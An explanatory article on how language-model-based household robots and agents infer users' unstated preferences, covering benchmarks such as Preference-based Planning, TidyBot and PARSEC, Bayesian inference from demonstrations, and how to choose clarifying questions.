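# How embodied AI agents built on language models learn what their users want, and how they get it wrong

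## What the agent has to learn, and why the instruction does not say it

An embodied agent is a robot, or a simulated robot, that perceives a physical space and acts in it. Over the past few years, engineers have built more and more of these agents around large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, so that people can instruct them in ordinary words. These instructions are usually short. Suppose a user tells a household robot to "prepare an apple". The robot has to decide which apple to take, whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. With just two options for each choice, the instruction allows sixteen ways to carry it out.

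The apple example comes from *Inferring the Unspoken*, a paper by Xu, Yang and colleagues on how agents might recover such choices from a user's past behaviour. They explain the gap with two older ideas about conversation. The linguist George Zipf's principle of least effort holds that people use no more words than they need, and the philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in. This works well between two people who share a kitchen, since each has watched the other eat breakfast hundreds of times, but a new robot has no such history. An instruction is underspecified if several different courses of action would satisfy it, and on this account nearly every household instruction is underspecified.

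Longer instructions would help only up to a point. The user would have to spell out every chore, and people have never put many of their habits into words. Xu and colleagues also draw on psychological research, much of it by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, which suggests that people partly construct their preferences as they choose. If that is right, a user may have no preference between thick and thin slices until they have to choose.

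### Goals, preferences and priors

The goal is the result the user requests, here an apple ready to eat. A preference is how this particular user wants the robot to reach the goal when several ways would satisfy the instruction. The boundary between them is not sharp. For someone who would rather go hungry than eat an unwashed apple, washing is in effect part of the goal, but the robot cannot learn this from the words "prepare an apple".

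Engineers write preferences down in two main forms. A preference rule is a sentence, such as "wash fruit before cutting it". A reward function scores outcomes or movements by how much the user is thought to want them. For example, it might give ten to a washed whole apple on the table by the door, six to the same apple on the kitchen counter, two to a sliced one, and zero to no apple at all. The rule is easy to read and correct, but it lacks the scores' information about how much each departure matters, which the robot needs when it cannot satisfy every wish at once. Both forms are estimates of what the user wants, and either can be wrong.

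Before the agent has any evidence about its user, it relies on a prior, meaning its assumptions about users in general. Language models have a rich prior because they have learned from a great deal of text about how people run their homes. A good prior is often enough, since most people do want fruit washed. It fails where a user is unusual, and Xu and colleagues complain that current models tend to use generic priors to settle the choices an instruction leaves open, even when evidence about the person is available. They study evidence from demonstrations, which are recordings of the user, or of a robot under human guidance, doing a task as the user wants it done.

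### Two designs, and where a preference enters each

*Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides embodied agents by how they reach decisions. A hierarchical agent has separate modules for perception, planning and execution. The planning module is often a language model, which receives the instruction, a description of the room and a list of the robot's existing skills, and outputs a sequence of those skills. For the apple, the sequence might be to move to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple, close the fridge, move to the table and put the apple down. Separate controllers, which engineers have written or trained beforehand, turn each step into motion.

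In this design, the user or an earlier stage of the system can add a preference to the planner's input as a text rule, and the planner changes the plan to follow it, for example by adding a trip to the sink. This requires no retraining, and the user can read the rule and object to it. However, the planner can only choose from its list of skills. If the "pick up" skill has one speed and one grip, nothing added to the planner's input will make the robot handle a ripe pear more gently.

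A vision-language-action model replaces the separate stages with a single network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Liang and colleagues trace the idea to RT-2, a Google DeepMind model from 2023. Its developers started with a network trained on images and text. They divided the range of possible movements into discrete tokens, which the network could output much as it outputs words, and trained it further on both internet data and robot recordings. Some later models produce continuous movements instead.

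Here a preference can enter in more places. The training recordings reflect the habits of the people who made them, so the network has a default way of setting down a cup before it is adapted to any user. Engineers can shift that default by training the network further on one user's demonstrations, or they can supply the preference as an extra input without changing the network's weights. Sunday, an American robotics company, supplies it as an input to the learned model that drives its home robot, Memo. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) describes how families use an app to choose how Memo sorts more than 20 types of garment into four piles, with no further training.

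A single network usually has no readable step between seeing and moving. If it acts directly after watching a few demonstrations, it has to identify the user's preference and plan in one pass, and Xu and colleagues point out that a failure at either job then looks the same from outside. The two designs can also be combined, with a language-model planner choosing the steps and passing each one to a vision-language-action model to carry out. In that case, a rule about washing belongs in the planner's input, and a wish for gentle handling has to reach the network that moves the arm.

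Home robots of late 2026 differ widely in how much they do on their own. In several weeks of trials that autumn, Memo folded 1,860 items of laundry in 20 homes that were new to it, with no remote control for 99.8% of the task time, as 周 reports. Tau Robotics' cleaning humanoids in San Francisco are operated by a person at a central location with help from AI, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a home robot called Neo that does chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it. A person who controls the robot can also make the choices that the instruction leaves out, so the robot has much less to infer.

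### Three ways to get the apple wrong

An agent can misunderstand the instruction. Told to leave the apple by the door, it might put the apple on the floor in front of the refrigerator door. It can also understand the instruction but be unable to carry it out, because the apple slips from the gripper or the robot has no skill for cutting. The failure that matters most here is a third kind, in which the agent completes the task but not in the way the user wanted. For example, the robot washes the apple, slices it and sets it on the table when the user wanted it whole.

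In that last case, nothing in the robot's log looks wrong, because every skill ran to completion. Many standard tests would also miss the failure. Xu and colleagues note that ALFRED, Habitat and LoTa-Bench, three test suites for simulated household agents, score task completion against explicit specifications. If the specification requires only an apple on the table, the sliced apple and the whole one get the same score.

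Each failure needs a different remedy. Better language understanding fixes the confusion about doors, and better hands prevent the dropped apple, but neither tells the robot what this user wants. A user who finds an apple in the wrong place can't tell which of the three failures occurred, since any of them could have caused it. One way to find out is to state the preference outright and run the same task again. If the error disappears, the robot was able to do the task and lacked only the knowledge of what its user wanted; otherwise, the fault lies in the planning or the execution.

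### The formal picture

Xu and colleagues set the problem out in two steps. Write *I* for the instruction, *E* for the environment as the robot now finds it, *C* for the evidence (a handful of demonstrations), *S* for a candidate preference and *A* for a sequence of actions. Then:

- Ŝ = the *S* that maximises P(*S* | *C*, *I*, *E*)
- Â = the *A* that maximises P(*A* | *I*, Ŝ, *E*)

The agent first picks the most probable preference given the demonstrations, the instruction and the room, and then picks the most probable plan given that preference. The hat on Ŝ marks it as an estimate, because the user's real preference is not among the inputs. If Ŝ is wrong, the agent has a wrong belief about what the user wants, and it can plan flawlessly from that belief and still deliver the wrong apple.

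The line about inferring the preference includes the instruction and the room because a demonstration usually shows several habits at once, and the current request determines which one is relevant. In one illustration from the paper, the user puts apples and oranges straight into the fridge after shopping, but on coming home takes an apple to the sink and then to the table. An agent that applied the shopping habit to a request for food would put the apple away.

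By Bayes' rule, if the demonstrations depend only on the preference, P(*S* | *C*, *I*, *E*) is proportional to P(*C* | *S*) × P(*S* | *I*, *E*). The first factor is how well the preference explains the behaviour, and the second, the prior, is how plausible the preference was beforehand. In an invented example, an agent starts out 80% sure that its user wants fruit washed, then sees the user carry an apple from the fridge straight to the table. A user who wants fruit washed would do this one time in ten, and any other user nine times in ten. The odds that the user wants fruit washed therefore fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A second such observation lowers the odds to 4:81, a probability of just under 5%.

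The agent learns this quickly only because it assumes the figure of one in ten, which may be wrong for this user. The user may wash all the fruit on the day of purchase. A fruit-washer with that routine would also carry apples straight from the fridge to the table, so the observations would favour neither hypothesis and the agent should have stayed at 80%. In that case, the agent has become confident of something false even though its observations were accurate and its arithmetic was correct.

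Another weakness of keeping only the most probable preference is that the agent discards how sure it was. Suppose it thinks there is a 55% chance that the user wants the apple cut. The two-step recipe cuts it, even though the agent could cut it later and can't undo the cut. If wrongly cutting the apple causes the user 10 units of annoyance and wrongly leaving it whole causes 2, the expected annoyance is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for cutting it and 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 for leaving it whole. An agent with a reward function *R* can make this comparison by choosing the *A* that maximises the sum, over all candidate preferences, of P(*S* | *C*, *I*, *E*) × *R*(*A*, *S*). Here it would leave the apple whole.

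### Kinds of preference

Xu and colleagues organise Preference-based Planning, their benchmark for inferring preferences from demonstrations, around three levels of preference. The simplest concern a single action, such as filling a glass halfway instead of to the brim. Others concern which object to use or where to put it. A user may want perishables in the fridge, and two users may want the same foods arranged in the same fridge in incompatible ways. To learn these preferences, the agent has to generalise, because the rule must cover objects it has never seen the user handle. If it sees the user put milk and yoghurt on one shelf, the rule could be "perishables", "dairy" or "white things". Preferences at the third level concern the order of steps, such as cleaning a surface before putting anything on it.

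Users also have preferences about how the robot moves. A user may want the robot to carry a full cup slowly and keep the cup well away from the laptop. Two robots could follow the same steps (pick up the cup, move to the desk, put it down) but carry the cup very differently, so a language-model planner that represents only steps cannot capture these preferences.

The kind of preference also determines what sort of record can reveal it. A photograph of a tidy kitchen shows where things go, but not whether the user wiped the counter before or after unpacking the shopping. To learn the order, the agent needs to see the work in progress. Even a complete log of the steps is not enough for the agent to learn how the user wants it to move. For that, it needs a record of the motion itself or the user's reaction to it.

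### Where the evidence comes from

Preference inference means working out a user's preference from behaviour, answers or corrections. Each source of evidence costs the user something different.

| Source | What the agent receives | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Recordings of the task done the user's way | Little effort if the agent observes ordinary life, though it means a camera in the kitchen; a good deal if the user must guide the robot through the task |
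| Asking | An answer in words | An interruption each time, and the work of putting a habit into words |
| Comparisons | A choice between two outcomes or two movements | A quick judgement, many times over |
| Corrections | A moved plate, a push on the arm, a "not there" | The mistake itself, then the effort of fixing it |
| Memory | Evidence from earlier days | Nothing at the time; later, a stored record of home life and the chore of fixing entries that have gone out of date |

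Xu and colleagues argue for learning by watching the user, and they contrast two robots to make the point. To serve one apple, the conventional robot asks which food the user wants, whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it. The robot they prefer consults the user's past behaviour and serves the apple without asking anything. The comparison is a little unfair to asking, because fruit that the user had already washed on the day of purchase would mislead the second robot, and a single question would prevent the mistake. However, the robot would have to know to ask about washing.

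A single comparison is easy for the user, but each choice between two options gives the agent at most one bit of information. Identifying which of the sixteen ways to prepare an apple the user prefers therefore takes at least four comparisons, even if the user answers consistently. Corrections are more informative because they concern an error the agent has made. Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who says nothing about the sliced apple may like it sliced or may dislike it but think complaining is too much trouble.

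## Learning a preference from a few demonstrations

An agent that learns by watching sees its user handle a few objects and then has to deal with many others. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to generalise from a few examples. The user typed in that the yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, and the dark purple shirt and black shirt in the closet. The researchers wrote these placements as lines of code and had the model complete a last line summarising them. The model produced the rule that light clothes belong in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. Given this rule and a list of new objects, it assigned black socks to the closet and a beige shirt to the drawer.

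To test the idea, Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios set in four kinds of room. Each scenario had between two and five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for each place. When the model first wrote a rule based on the examples, it put 91.2% of the new objects in the right place. Without writing a rule, it got 78.5% right. Its placements were still generally sensible, but they were less often the ones the user wanted. With no examples, it got 45.6% right. With a rule written by a person, it got 97.5% right, so the model's own rules were good but not perfect. Older language models did worse, partly because their "rule" was often just a list of the example objects, which didn't help them place new ones.

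The rule also made the robot's vision easier, because an image classifier can tell light clothes from dark ones more easily than it can name every garment. On photographs from the robot's camera, the classifier recognised 95.5% of objects when it chose among the rule's categories, but 52.3% when it chose among the names of all the objects in the tests. The real robot put 85.0% of 240 objects in the right place. Its failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects. The language model chose correctly for every object the overhead cameras located.

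These results come from an easy test, so they don't show that preference inference is nearly solved. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so each one had a neat rule that every example illustrated. The user also typed the examples, so the robot didn't have to infer them from what it saw.

### The Preference-based Planning benchmark

Xu and colleagues took away much of this help in Preference-based Planning. The 2026 version of their benchmark contains 290 preferences: 75 about a single action, 135 about which objects to use and where to put them, and 80 about the order of steps. Each test gives the agent three demonstrations, a new scene and an instruction that doesn't state the preference. The 5,000 tests are spread over 50 simulated scenes such as kitchens, offices and grocery stores. The main experiments use only the preferences about objects and places ("placement tasks" from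 here on) and those about order ("ordering tasks").

The demonstrations carry no labels, and some may be irrelevant to the current instruction. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately included unrelated demonstrations in an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*. Some models receive the demonstrations as video from the demonstrator's viewpoint. Others receive a written description of the scene and a log of every action, which simulates perfect visual perception.

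In one case from Xu and colleagues, an agent has to learn from three demonstrations that the user wants fruit on the bed, which general knowledge about households would not suggest. In the first demonstration, an orange and an apple go to the bed and a DVD goes to the table. In the second, a banana and an orange go to the bed and a club sandwich goes to the countertop. In the third, a strawberry goes to the bed, a pen to the table and a textbook to the bookshelf. The sandwich is the most informative object, because without it "food goes on the bed" would fit the demonstrations just as well. The new scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, put all three on the bed. GPT-4.1, working from the text log, moved only the grape and the banana.

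The researchers' own method has two stages, with one prompt for each step of the formal description above. In the first, the model states the preference by picking a sentence from the prompt's list of all the possible preferences. In the second, it receives that sentence and writes a plan. The list makes the task easier than it would be in a home, where nobody can supply such a list.

### Where the planning error comes from

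Xu and colleagues compared three ways of producing a plan. In the end-to-end condition, the model produced a sequence of actions directly from the demonstrations. In the two-stage condition, it stated a preference first. In the third, the researchers gave it the true preference. They scored each plan by its edit distance from a reference plan, which is the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. A plan that leaves out "go to the sink" and "wash the apple" but is otherwise correct scores 2. The reference plans average about 16 actions for placement tasks and 36 for ordering tasks.

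| Model and input | Task | End-to-end | Two-stage | True preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text | Placement | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, text | Ordering | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Placement | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Ordering | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

Averaged over both kinds of task, GPT-5.5's error falls from 14.00 end-to-end to 7.45 with two stages and 4.96 with the true preference. Gemini's falls from 16.62 to 8.43 to 5.20. Supplying the preference therefore removes about two-thirds of each model's end-to-end error. This part of the error comes from a lack of information about what the user wanted. It can't come from an inability to plan, because the model, the scene and the available actions stay the same throughout. It also can't come from misunderstanding the request, because every language model in the study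 satisfied the literal instruction more than 95% of the time.

The case is strongest for placement tasks. The two-stage and true-preference conditions use the same planning prompt and differ only in the sentence that states the preference. Replacing the model's sentence with the correct one lowers GPT-5.5's edit count from 2.41 to almost zero.

On ordering tasks, by contrast, planning is the bigger problem once a model has stated a preference. Even when given the true preference, both models produce plans about ten edits away from a 36-step reference plan, and this error makes up roughly four-fifths of their two-stage error. Part of it may come from the scoring, which compares each plan with a single reference and enforces strict order on these tasks. A plan that puts cleaning before cooking, as the user wants, could still lose points for ordering some unrelated steps differently from the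 reference.

About three-quarters of Gemini's improvement from end-to-end to two-stage planning came from directing the model to consider the user's preference at all, and the rest came from having it put the preference into words. Xu and colleagues tested this by telling the models to work out the preference silently and output only the plan. Gemini's average error dropped from 16.62 with end-to-end planning to 10.14 with the silent version and 8.19 when it stated the preference. These figures come from a separate comparison, whose two-stage figure differs slightly from the main one.

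Stating the preference is still useful in practice. When the demonstrations showed a user washing fruit before cutting it, end-to-end Gemini often skipped the brief wash. With two stages, it first wrote a sentence about going to the sink before using the knife, and was then much more likely to plan the wash.

### What the demonstrations add

Xu and colleagues measured how accurate the stated preference was before any planning, with the three demonstrations and without them. They also ran a version in which the demonstrations and the test used the same room and objects.

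| Model and input | Task | Demonstrations from the same room | Demonstrations from other rooms | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, text | Placement | 95.0% | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5, text | Ordering | 86.9% | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Placement | 65.9% | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | Ordering | 68.2% | 52.1% | 14.3% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time with demonstrations from other rooms and 50% without any. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, did so 58% and 23% of the time. The demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's score by 59 percentage points on ordering tasks but only about ten on placement tasks. The placement gain was small because GPT-5.5 already picked the right preference from the list 82% of the time knowing nothing about the user. Many of the placement preferences must be fairly conventional, or easy to guess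 from the instruction and the objects in the scene. A high placement score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about a particular person. Placements were harder to guess in TidyBot's scenarios, where fewer than half of those based on common sense alone were right.

The gap between text and video is harder to interpret, because no model in the 2026 experiments received both. GPT-5.5 might be better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at this kind of inference, but Xu and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that vision accounts for much of the gap. They tested two closely related versions of GPT-4. The version given action logs named 77% of preferences correctly, and the version given video named 43%.

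Between the two editions, accuracy from text rose from 77% with GPT-4 to 85% with GPT-5.5, and the best result from video rose from 43% to 58%. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do. Planning for ordering tasks has improved more slowly. When the models were given the true preference, GPT-4's plans were 12.29 edits from the reference and GPT-5.5's were 9.77.

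### More examples, and a different room

Xu and colleagues tried giving models one, two, three and five demonstrations. Accuracy and planning generally improved with each increase, but the gains shrank. EILEV, a small video model, sometimes did worse with five, apparently because the extra footage acted as noise.

*DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found a similar levelling-off with real people's preferences. In the study, 199 people each set five virtual tables to their liking, choosing from 25 plates, 25 cups and so on. A vision-language model then tried to set a table for each person. With no examples, it picked exactly the right item 3.7% of the time, about as often as a random choice within each category would. Given two of the person's earlier tables as examples, it picked the right item 9.0% of the time, and given four, 8.9%. Layout error fell by a third with two examples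 and by only another 7% with four.

Matching the exact plate is a strict standard, since someone who chose one blue plate might be happy with another. Newman and colleagues also asked people to rate slightly altered versions of their own tables, to find out how much layout error they would accept. They estimated that about half of the model's tables would be acceptable to at least one person in five, which is still a low bar for a robot meant to learn a particular user's preferences.

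A preference should also survive a change of room. In the second table above, moving to a new room costs both models two or three points on placement tasks. On ordering tasks it costs GPT-5.5 nine points and Gemini sixteen. The video models also tended to succeed on different test cases in the two settings, which suggests that they had partly learned the look of a room along with the user's habit. (How an agent comes to learn a feature that merely coincides with a preference is a matter for a later section.)

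Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that putting a preference into words helps it transfer, since the sentence "wash fruit before cutting it" contains nothing about the tiles or the lighting. The argument is plausible, but these numbers don't establish it, because both models had to state the preference in both rooms and differed in their input. Researchers could settle the question by testing whether the two-stage method's advantage over end-to-end planning grows when the room changes.

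### Real users are looser than rules

Preference-based Planning and TidyBot both began with a preference and produced behaviour that followed it, but real people's behaviour is less consistent. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange household objects online in pictures of pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Each person arranged six different sets of objects in the same piece of furniture. Their benchmark, PARSEC, gives an agent five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and the agent has to place the remaining objects. By hiding different objects each time, the researchers got 110,000 test examples from 432 arrangements.

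For one fridge, five of these users were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than two invented users who followed fixed rules, such as keeping fresh produce on the middle shelf. The real users also varied more in how closely they resembled one another. Someone might put the peanut butter on a different shelf each time because they care about keeping it near the bread. An agent that looks for one correct shelf will misread this person's preference, however carefully it watches.

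Ramachandruni and Chernova designed a method called ContextSortLM for such users. A language model first writes rules for each past arrangement, then merges them into one structured record that can list several acceptable places for the same kind of object. Finally, it uses this record and what is already on the shelves to place the new objects. If the mugs are on the left this week, a new mug should go there too, even though the user has kept mugs on the right before.

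ContextSortLM put 59% of objects on the surface the user had chosen. A version of APRICOT that could not ask questions reached 53%, and a variant of TidyBot that drew its rules from one randomly chosen past arrangement reached 44%. All three used the same GPT-4 model from 2023, so the differences come from how each method used the evidence and, for the TidyBot variant, from having less of it.

TidyBot's 44% here is not comparable with its original 91%, because the tasks differ in many ways. In PARSEC, for instance, an agent loses a point for putting a mug on the left-hand shelf when the user happened to put it on the right, even if the user would not have minded. The researchers therefore had 108 other people look at a user's past arrangements and judge each method's result. For furniture with several kinds of surface, 61% of raters said that ContextSortLM's result matched the user's preferences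 perfectly. For furniture with identical shelves, around 40% said so, slightly fewer than for APRICOT. When the raters ranked the methods, few of the differences were statistically significant. The raters tolerated most variations, but objected when an unsuitable object took up a special-purpose place such as the vegetable drawer.

Because ContextSortLM allows for users who keep the same kind of object in several places, it may record the fridge as a place for mugs when someone absent-mindedly leaves a coffee mug there. It cannot tell from a single arrangement whether the user put the mug there by mistake or on purpose. Requiring it to see a mug in the fridge more than once before accepting that place would filter out the slips, but it would also slow down learning about people who really do keep things in several places.

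### What three examples prove

In all of these studies, an agent generalizes from a handful of cases. How far it should generalize depends on how it came to see those cases rather than others, which it cannot learn from the cases themselves.

Suppose a robot watches its user put three items in the fridge: milk, yoghurt and raw chicken. The house has 20 foods, 8 of them perishable. The robot considers two possible rules, that only perishables go in the fridge or that all food does. Because the household has had ants before, the robot starts with a prior probability of 0.8 for "all food" and 0.2 for "perishables".

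Assume first that the demonstrations are random draws from the foods that the rule covers, and that the same food can come up twice. Under "perishables", the chance of seeing any particular perishable food is 1 in 8. Under "all food", it is 1 in 20. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "perishables" by (1/8) ÷ (1/20) = 2.5, starting from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25:

- After one item, the odds are 0.625, a probability of 0.38.
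- After two, they are about 1.56, a probability of 0.61.
- After three, they are about 3.91, a probability of 0.80.

Everything the robot saw is consistent with the rule "all food". But the rule becomes less likely, because if it were correct, it would be something of a coincidence that three random foods were all perishable.

Suppose instead that the user put away whatever was at hand. The milk was on the counter because someone had just made tea, and it would have been there under either rule. Both rules put it in the fridge, so seeing it go there favours neither. The probability of "perishables" stays at 0.2 whether the robot sees one such item or thirty. The robot needs a contrasting example. Seeing the user put a single tin of beans in the cupboard would rule out "all food". The club sandwich on the countertop provided the same kind of contrast in the example of the fruit on the bed.

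The three demonstrations are the same in both versions, so the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.80 comes from assuming that they were random draws. A robot can learn a lot from a few examples only by assuming something about how they were chosen, and if that assumption is false, it can learn the wrong preference. Suppose the user keeps all food in the fridge but happens to be unpacking a bag from the dairy counter. After ten items, a robot that assumes random draws will be more than 99.9% sure of "perishables". It will leave the bread out of the fridge, and more demonstrations of the same kind would make it more confident in its mistake.

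A learner can assume that examples were drawn at random from the cases that fit the rule, which psychologists call strong sampling, or that they were whatever was at hand, which they call weak sampling. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* studied how people extend a property from a few members of a category to others, and found that their judgements depend heavily on how they believe the examples were selected. A language model that names a rule after reading three demonstrations must also be treating them as some kind of sample, but it has no setting that an engineer could inspect to see which kind.

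The benchmarks also differ in how they choose demonstrations. For Preference-based Planning, Xu and colleagues picked a preference first, then a scene, then relevant objects, and had a program act the preference out. Their demonstrations are therefore close to samples drawn from the preference, and a model that assumes this will usually be right. In PARSEC, the researchers chose the objects and the users decided only where to put them, which is closer to putting away whatever is at hand. A robot in a home must also retrieve the relevant demonstrations from its memory, and its retrieval method affects which ones it learns from.

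### When the robot assumes it is being taught

A user who knows that a robot is learning might choose demonstrations to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot wrongly assumes that a user is doing this. In the paper's example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. It sees someone take the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply going somewhere might be equally likely to take either route, while someone teaching the robot would cross the grass to show that it is allowed.

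Starting from even odds, a "literal" robot, which assumes the person is behaving ordinarily, should now be two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits. A "pedagogic" robot, which assumes the person is teaching it, will be certain. That certainty is unfounded if the person was just out for a walk.

Milli and Dragan proved that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Write U(*H*, *R*) for how well a human and a robot do together. Then:

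U(pedagogic *H*, pedagogic *R*) ≥ U(pedagogic *H*, literal *R*) ≥ U(literal *H*, literal *R*) ≥ U(literal *H*, pedagogic *R*)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is defined as the best possible partner for the human it assumes. The middle one holds because a human who teaches is trying to help the literal robot, so we assume they do at least as well with it as a human who doesn't teach. A pedagogic robot with an ordinary user therefore ranks last on any task.

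Milli and Dragan then used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player points, so a robot had eight possible reward functions to choose between. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their moves and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The pedagogic robot was less accurate than the literal one with participants who were not teaching, as the theorem predicts. It was also slightly less accurate with those who were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant.

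Part of the reason is that people teach unevenly. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the participants in the teaching group, and the rest behaved more as though they were just playing. But when the researchers simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had described. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help either, because such a model can still be worse for inferring what people want.

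A coloured grid is much simpler than a kitchen, but the asymmetry matters for any robot that learns by watching, because most of what it sees in a home will be people going about their day. Even when a user announces a lesson, the robot may do better to treat the demonstration as ordinary behaviour and wait for more evidence, such as the tin of beans.

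## Asking the user: which questions to put and what they cost

A robot may not know whether its user keeps all food in the fridge or only perishables. It could wait until it sees the user put a tin of beans in the cupboard, or it could ask, and one accurate answer would settle it. But language models often guess where a person would ask, and an agent that asks about everything soon annoys its user. Designers have to get the model to ask at all, and to choose questions whose answers are worth the interruption.

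### Why language models assume

*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a household robot that was asked for a "timekeeping device" when more than one object matched the description. The robot had a tool for asking the user questions, and its training had rewarded it for using the tool, but it picked up the wrong object without asking. Failures like this, in which the agent leaves out a key action, made up 17% of its failures.

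Agents that do office work on a computer behave similarly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each of underspecified office tasks and let them question the user at any point. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models from all three companies may ask more.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that language models ask for clarification and acknowledge what they have heard less than people do, and write as though the two sides already understood each other. Training is part of the cause, since models trained on records of which replies people prefer asked and acknowledged even less. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) suggests this happens because raters usually compare replies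 without seeing how the conversation would continue, so a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question. It proposes having raters answer the question and read the model's next reply before they judge. Models trained on these later judgements gave better answers and could learn when a question was worthwhile.

Instructing a model to ask is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either did so on every query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information. A high rate of asking is therefore weak evidence that an agent judges well when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed widely in how often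 they judged correctly.

Unlike a chatbot, a robot can also look again. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) distinguishes what the robot can't yet see from what the instruction leaves out. Moving the camera can reveal a second mug behind the kettle, but not which mug the user wants.

### Choosing a question

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, give a test for what to ask about. They call an attribute of an action a preference dimension if its value affects which option the user prefers. For a drink, the dimensions might be temperature, sweetness and caffeine. An agent should ask about a dimension if the available actions differ along it and the conversation has not yet shown what the user wants. If the house contains only cold drinks, a question about temperature would waste the user's time.

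Several dimensions may pass this test, and information theory can help choose between them. Suppose a robot thinks its user is equally likely to want iced tea, iced coffee, hot tea or hot coffee. Entropy measures the robot's uncertainty as the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the options, where *p* is the probability of each, and here it is 2 bits. A question's value is how much its answer should reduce the entropy on average.

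- "Hot or cold?" splits the options two and two. Either answer leaves two equally likely drinks, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question yields 2 − 1 = 1 bit.
- "Would you like iced tea?" splits them one and three. A yes, with probability 1/4, leaves no uncertainty. A no, with probability 3/4, leaves three equally likely drinks, or about 1.58 bits. The expected remainder is 3/4 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the question yields about 0.81.

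To identify which of four drinks the user wants, a robot always needs two questions if each one halves the options, and 2.25 on average if it asks about one drink at a time. For the sixteen ways to prepare an apple, it needs four questions by halving and an average of about 8.4 by asking about one option at a time.

Splitting the options evenly is not always best. If the robot already gives iced tea a probability of one half and the other three drinks one sixth each, asking about iced tea yields one bit of information, while asking "hot or cold?" yields only 0.92. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a dietary advice system that makes this comparison at every turn. It considers questions about single medical conditions and about whole families of conditions, and asks the one with the largest expected reduction in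 entropy.

A system should choose a question by how much it expects to learn about the user's preference from the answer, not simply by how hard the answer is to predict. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of a system that wants to learn someone's taste in films and asks about their favourite ice cream. The answer is very hard to predict, but it yields no information about films. The expected information is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy the answer would still have if the system already knew the preference. For the ice cream question, the two are equal, so the difference is zero.

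The same subtraction lowers the value of questions that people answer unreliably. If the user answers "hot or cold?" wrongly one time in ten, perhaps because the answer depends on the weather, the question yields 0.53 bits instead of 1. The narrower question about iced tea is then better, if the user answers it reliably. *Asking What Matters* (2026) applies this concern to programming tasks. Its small trained model favours questions that are relevant to the task and that users can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

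Measuring a question in bits also leaves out how much the user cares about the answer. Asking whether someone wants their coffee hot and asking which of two identical spoons they want might each yield one bit, but only the coffee question is worth an interruption. A robot with a reward function can weigh the answers by how much they would improve its action. Some planners use a statistical method called conformal prediction for the separate decision of whether the robot is uncertain enough to ask at all.

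### What form the question should take

Users find some questions easier to answer than others. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared three forms of a method called GATE: GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented a concrete example for the user to judge. They aimed to minimise α × (the user's effort) + β × (disagreement between the model's choices and the user's), where α and β are weights. In practice, they held effort roughly fixed by giving each person five minutes, then measured how well GPT-4 predicted that person's decisions.

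Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three topics: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. In six of ten comparisons, GATE's questions led to better final predictions than a paragraph written by the user. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on every topic, though not always by a statistically significant margin. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

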